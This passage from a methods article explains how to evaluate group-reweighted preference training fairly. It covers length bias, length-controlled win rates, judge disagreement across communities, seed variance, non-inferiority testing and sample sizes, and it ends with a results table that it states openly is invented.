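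Reweighting can itself make answers longer. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, report that the preferred response was the longer one in 57% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. In early DPO training, these pairs push the model toward longer answers and the other pairs push it toward shorter ones. Applied to length, their test for which side will win is

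$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\,d_{\text{short}}}{p\,d_{\text{long}}}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a longer preferred response, and $d_{\text{long}}$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ are the average length differences in the two kinds of pair. A value below 1 predicts longer answers. The same test, applied to length, correctness or safety as appropriate, predicted whether the model would drift on all six datasets that Liu and Yan tried.

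Developers can calculate this ratio under different group weights before training. Suppose the preferred response is longer in 52% of group A's pairs and 65% of group B's, with equal average length differences. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, $p$ is 0.533 and $\rho$ is 0.88. With weights of 0.22 and 0.78, $p$ is 0.621 and $\rho$ is 0.61. The net push toward longer answers, which is proportional to $2p-1$, is about 3.7 times as strong under the second weights as under the first.

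A length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if the answers were equally long. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes the method used by the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2, which adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(\text{1 beats 2}) = \sigma(q_1 - q_2 + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the strengths of the two models, $\ell$ is the relative difference in length and $\gamma$ measures the effect of length on the verdict. Setting $\ell$ to zero gives the corrected win rate. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), earlier work found that length control raised one automatic benchmark's agreement with public human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

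Correcting for length can change the result considerably. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some methods that repeat preference training over several rounds were producing answers of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, although their length-controlled win rates had stalled. But the correction can also hide a real gain for a group that wants more detail. Papers should report raw and length-controlled win rates and the average answer length for each group.

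*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that when groups disagree systematically, a general-purpose judge can match the overall label and still differ from every group's judgments. If one such judge scores both groups' answers, both win rates may rise only because the answers better match what that judge scores highly.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared judge models with representatives of five African communities, who rated how well stories reflected their cultures. For the AmaXhosa, the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the representatives' ratings (about 0.3), and the correlation was not statistically significant. For Xichangana stories, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the representatives' average of 24.5. An excess like this, if constant, would not affect a win rate, but a weak correlation would, because the judge would often pick the wrong story.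 The Xichangana representatives also agreed poorly with one another, so their average is an uncertain standard.

Researchers can check a judge against each group's own choices before using it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does this by comparing a judge model with a typical annotator from one group, using only that group's annotations.

### Subgroups that lose

Broad groups can make a trade-off look like a Pareto gain. Suppose a group has 900 members. If 800 of them gain two points and 100 lose ten, the group's average still rises by 0.67 points. Splitting the group reveals the loss, but results for smaller groups are noisier.

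*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, shows how large this noise can be. Two runs of KTO, another preference-training method, differed only in their random seed. They scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on one subgroup of 200 questions. Two runs of SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, both scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on those 200 questions.

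If researchers test 20 subgroups that reweighting did not affect, each at the 5% level, they can expect one false positive on average. They therefore need to choose the subgroups before they see the results and repeat the comparison with several seeds.

### The test in order

The order of these steps matters because an error in an early step can invalidate the later ones.

1. Fix compute and information. Both methods get the same pairs, the same number of steps and the same access to group labels.
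2. Tune both methods equally. They get the same number of trials, and a single rule, based on validation data, selects the settings and checkpoint for both. Retraining the winners with new seeds removes most of the luck from the search.
3. Sweep fixed weights. With two groups, the minority's weight might range from its share of the data to 0.8 in about six steps, with separate tuning at each one. The best results form the observed front.
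4. Retrain with the robust run's average weights. The new run holds these weights fixed from the first step, which separates the value of the weights themselves from the value of changing them during training.
5. Train the pooled baseline for longer, with its own learning-rate schedule, until its training loss levels off.
6. Repeat the comparison at a second model size. Rankings can reverse. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that SimPO scored ten points below DPO on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but two points above it with 7 billion.
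7. Report every group on training loss, held-out loss and win rate.

The table shows what different outcomes suggest. Several can occur together, since a gain can have more than one source.

| Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears after equal tuning | Poor baseline |
| Every group gains on training loss, but the gain shrinks when the baseline trains longer | Underfitting |
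| Groups trade off on training loss, but all gain on held-out loss | Better generalization |
| The majority loses at the smaller size but not at the larger one | Limited capacity |
| Groups trade off at both sizes until the prompt names the group | Opposed preferences |
| All win rates rise, but held-out losses do not improve | Judge bias, or better text of a kind the pairs do not cover |
| The robust run beats the observed front, but its average weights held fixed do not | Benefit from changing the weights during training |

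Gradients can help explain the second outcome. Checking the one-step condition from "What gradient conflict does and does not predict" several times during training shows whether aligned gradients could have turned underfitting into a gain for every group.

A robust run that falls on the observed front may still be useful, because it found good weights without a sweep. But it does not show that robust reweighting can reach results that fixed weights cannot.

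### How much data a claim of no harm needs

If a method has no true effect on either of two groups, each group's estimate still has a 50% chance of rising. If the two estimates are independent, both rise 25% of the time. Across eight independent attempts, such as different seeds or settings, there is a 90% chance that at least one shows both groups rising ($1-0.75^8 = 0.90$). The two groups share a model, so their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, both estimates rise a third of the time.

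A group may have been harmed even if its loss was not statistically significant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that the test was too small, yet researchers often take it to show that the group was unharmed. The correct tool is a non-inferiority test. The researcher first states a margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice. The group passes if the whole confidence interval for its change lies above minus the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for making automated decisions, uses a margin of two points for accuracy and recommends a smaller one where errors have serious consequences.

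A claim of a Pareto gain within the margin requires every group to pass this test and at least one to show an improvement greater than zero. If the researcher did not name that group in advance, the test for improvement also needs a correction for the number of groups.

The margin determines how much data the test needs. Suppose each method's answers compete against the same opponent, with a win rate $p$ near 50%. To rule out a loss of $\delta$, each method needs about

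$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent judgments per group. The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing a method that causes a loss of $\delta$ to 5%, and 0.842 gives a method with no effect an 80% chance of passing. For a margin of two points, $n$ is about 7,700. With 50 judgments, one for each evaluation prompt in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, the smallest loss that the test could reliably rule out is about 25 points.

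Paired comparisons need less data. If both methods answer the same prompts, only prompts on which their verdicts differ affect the estimated change. If these make up a share $d$ of all prompts, $d$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula.

| Share of prompts with different verdicts | Prompts needed for a two-point margin |
|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated verdicts) | 7,700 |
| 20% | 3,100 |
| 10% | 1,500 |

Each prompt still needs two judgments, one per method, unless the judge compares the two methods' answers directly. With direct comparison, ruling out a win rate of 48% or lower takes about 3,900 judgments in total, compared with 15,400 for two separate sets of prompts.

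Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates error due to the choice of test questions from error due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the second, which is usually the larger in paired comparisons. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was 11 points with unpaired single answers, eight with pairing or averaging alone, and between two and four with both.

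Repeated judgments from one annotator are not independent either. If each annotator judges ten pairs and the correlation between one annotator's judgments is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1.9, from 7,700 to about 14,700. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for this kind of clustered data.

Adding groups makes the test harder to pass. If a method harms nobody and has an 80% chance of passing in each of five groups, its chance of passing in all five is 33% when the results are independent. Raising that to 80% would take about 14,100 judgments per method in each group. But requiring the method to pass in every group does not increase the risk of a false claim. If any group loses at least the margin, the method can pass overall only by wrongly passing in that group, which happens at most 5% of the time.

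More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs. Li trained 20 variants of DPO, including a distributionally robust one, with five seeds each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. None of the variants was significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons.

At that level of variation, ruling out a two-point loss takes about 16 training runs per method, even with unlimited test prompts. The estimate is uncertain, because another set of three DPO runs by Li at the same model size had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Li also found that a software error in the original experiments had made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs, so a standard deviation of exactly zero is a warning sign.

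Other studies disagree about how much seeds matter:

- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO across three seeds.
- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.
- Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, saw scores range over 7.7 points across three seeds, though with supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training.

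Researchers therefore need to measure this variation in their own setting, for each group separately.

### An invented results table

The figures below are invented. Group A has 900 pairs and group B has 100. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second. Both win rates are percentages against the same opponent, and the last column gives the average number of words per answer. The margin, set in advance, is two points. Every difference in win rate has a standard error of 0.6 points, which includes variation between seeds. The researchers chose all settings using separate validation data.

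| Run | Training loss | Held-out loss | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pooled, default settings | 0.530 / 0.640 | 0.560 / 0.668 | 52.0 / 47.0 | 52.0 / 47.0 | 210 |
| 2. Group DRO, tuned | 0.510 / 0.550 | 0.549 / 0.629 | 56.2 / 55.5 | 53.0 / 52.5 | 295 |
| 3. Pooled, tuned | 0.480 / 0.610 | 0.535 / 0.650 | 55.0 / 49.0 | 55.0 / 49.0 | 215 |
| 4. Pooled, tuned, three times the steps | 0.478 / 0.607 | 0.536 / 0.656 | 55.1 / 48.8 | 55.0 / 48.7 | 216 |
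| 5. Group DRO's average weights, fixed at 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.509 / 0.551 | 0.548 / 0.630 | 56.0 / 55.2 | 53.1 / 52.4 | 290 |
| 6. Best fixed weights, 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.486 / 0.570 | 0.531 / 0.622 | 56.1 / 53.4 | 55.8 / 53.0 | 222 |
| 7. Larger model, pooled, tuned | 0.450 / 0.560 | 0.512 / 0.625 | 60.0 / 55.0 | 60.0 / 55.0 | 214 |
| 8. Larger model, fixed at 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.453 / 0.535 | 0.511 / 0.607 | 60.3 / 57.2 | 60.1 / 57.0 | 219 |

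A careless researcher would publish the comparison of runs 1 and 2, in which group DRO is better for both groups on every measure. But group DRO also lowers the pooled training loss, the average weighted by group size, from 0.541 to 0.514. Run 1 was trained to minimize that loss, so it had not reached its optimum.

Run 3 corrects the tuning. Its pooled training loss is 0.493, lower than group DRO's, and comparing it with run 2 now shows a trade-off on both training and held-out loss. Group DRO still has the higher uncorrected win rate for both groups, but its answers are 37% longer. After length control, group DRO lowers A's win rate by 2.0 points and raises B's by 3.5. A fails the non-inferiority test because its one-sided 95% lower bound is a drop of 3.0 points. If A's members want longer answers, the length correction could exaggerate this drop, but A's higher held-out loss also suggests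 harm.

Underfitting is unlikely to explain any remaining gain, because tripling the steps in Run 4 lowers the pooled training loss by only 0.002 and slightly raises held-out loss for both groups.

Run 5 reproduces group DRO's results almost exactly, so changing the weights during training added nothing. The longer answers also appear in this run, which suggests they come from the greater weight on B's pairs.

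Run 6 produces the real gain. Compared with run 3, A's training loss rises by 0.006 and B's falls by 0.040, but held-out loss falls for both. This pattern suggests better generalization. A's length-controlled win rate rises by 0.8 points, with a lower bound of −0.2, so A passes the non-inferiority test, but its gain is not proven. B's win rate rises by 4.0 points, with a lower bound of 3.0. Run 6 also beats group DRO for both groups on held-out loss and length-controlled win rate, because group DRO gave B too much weight.

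Runs 7 and 8 repeat the comparison with a larger model. Group A again passes, with a change of 0.1 points, and group B gains 2.0 points instead of 4.0. Limited capacity may explain part of B's gain in the smaller model, but not all of it. The larger model with pooled training also beats run 6 on length-controlled win rate for both groups without reweighting, though B's held-out loss is slightly higher.
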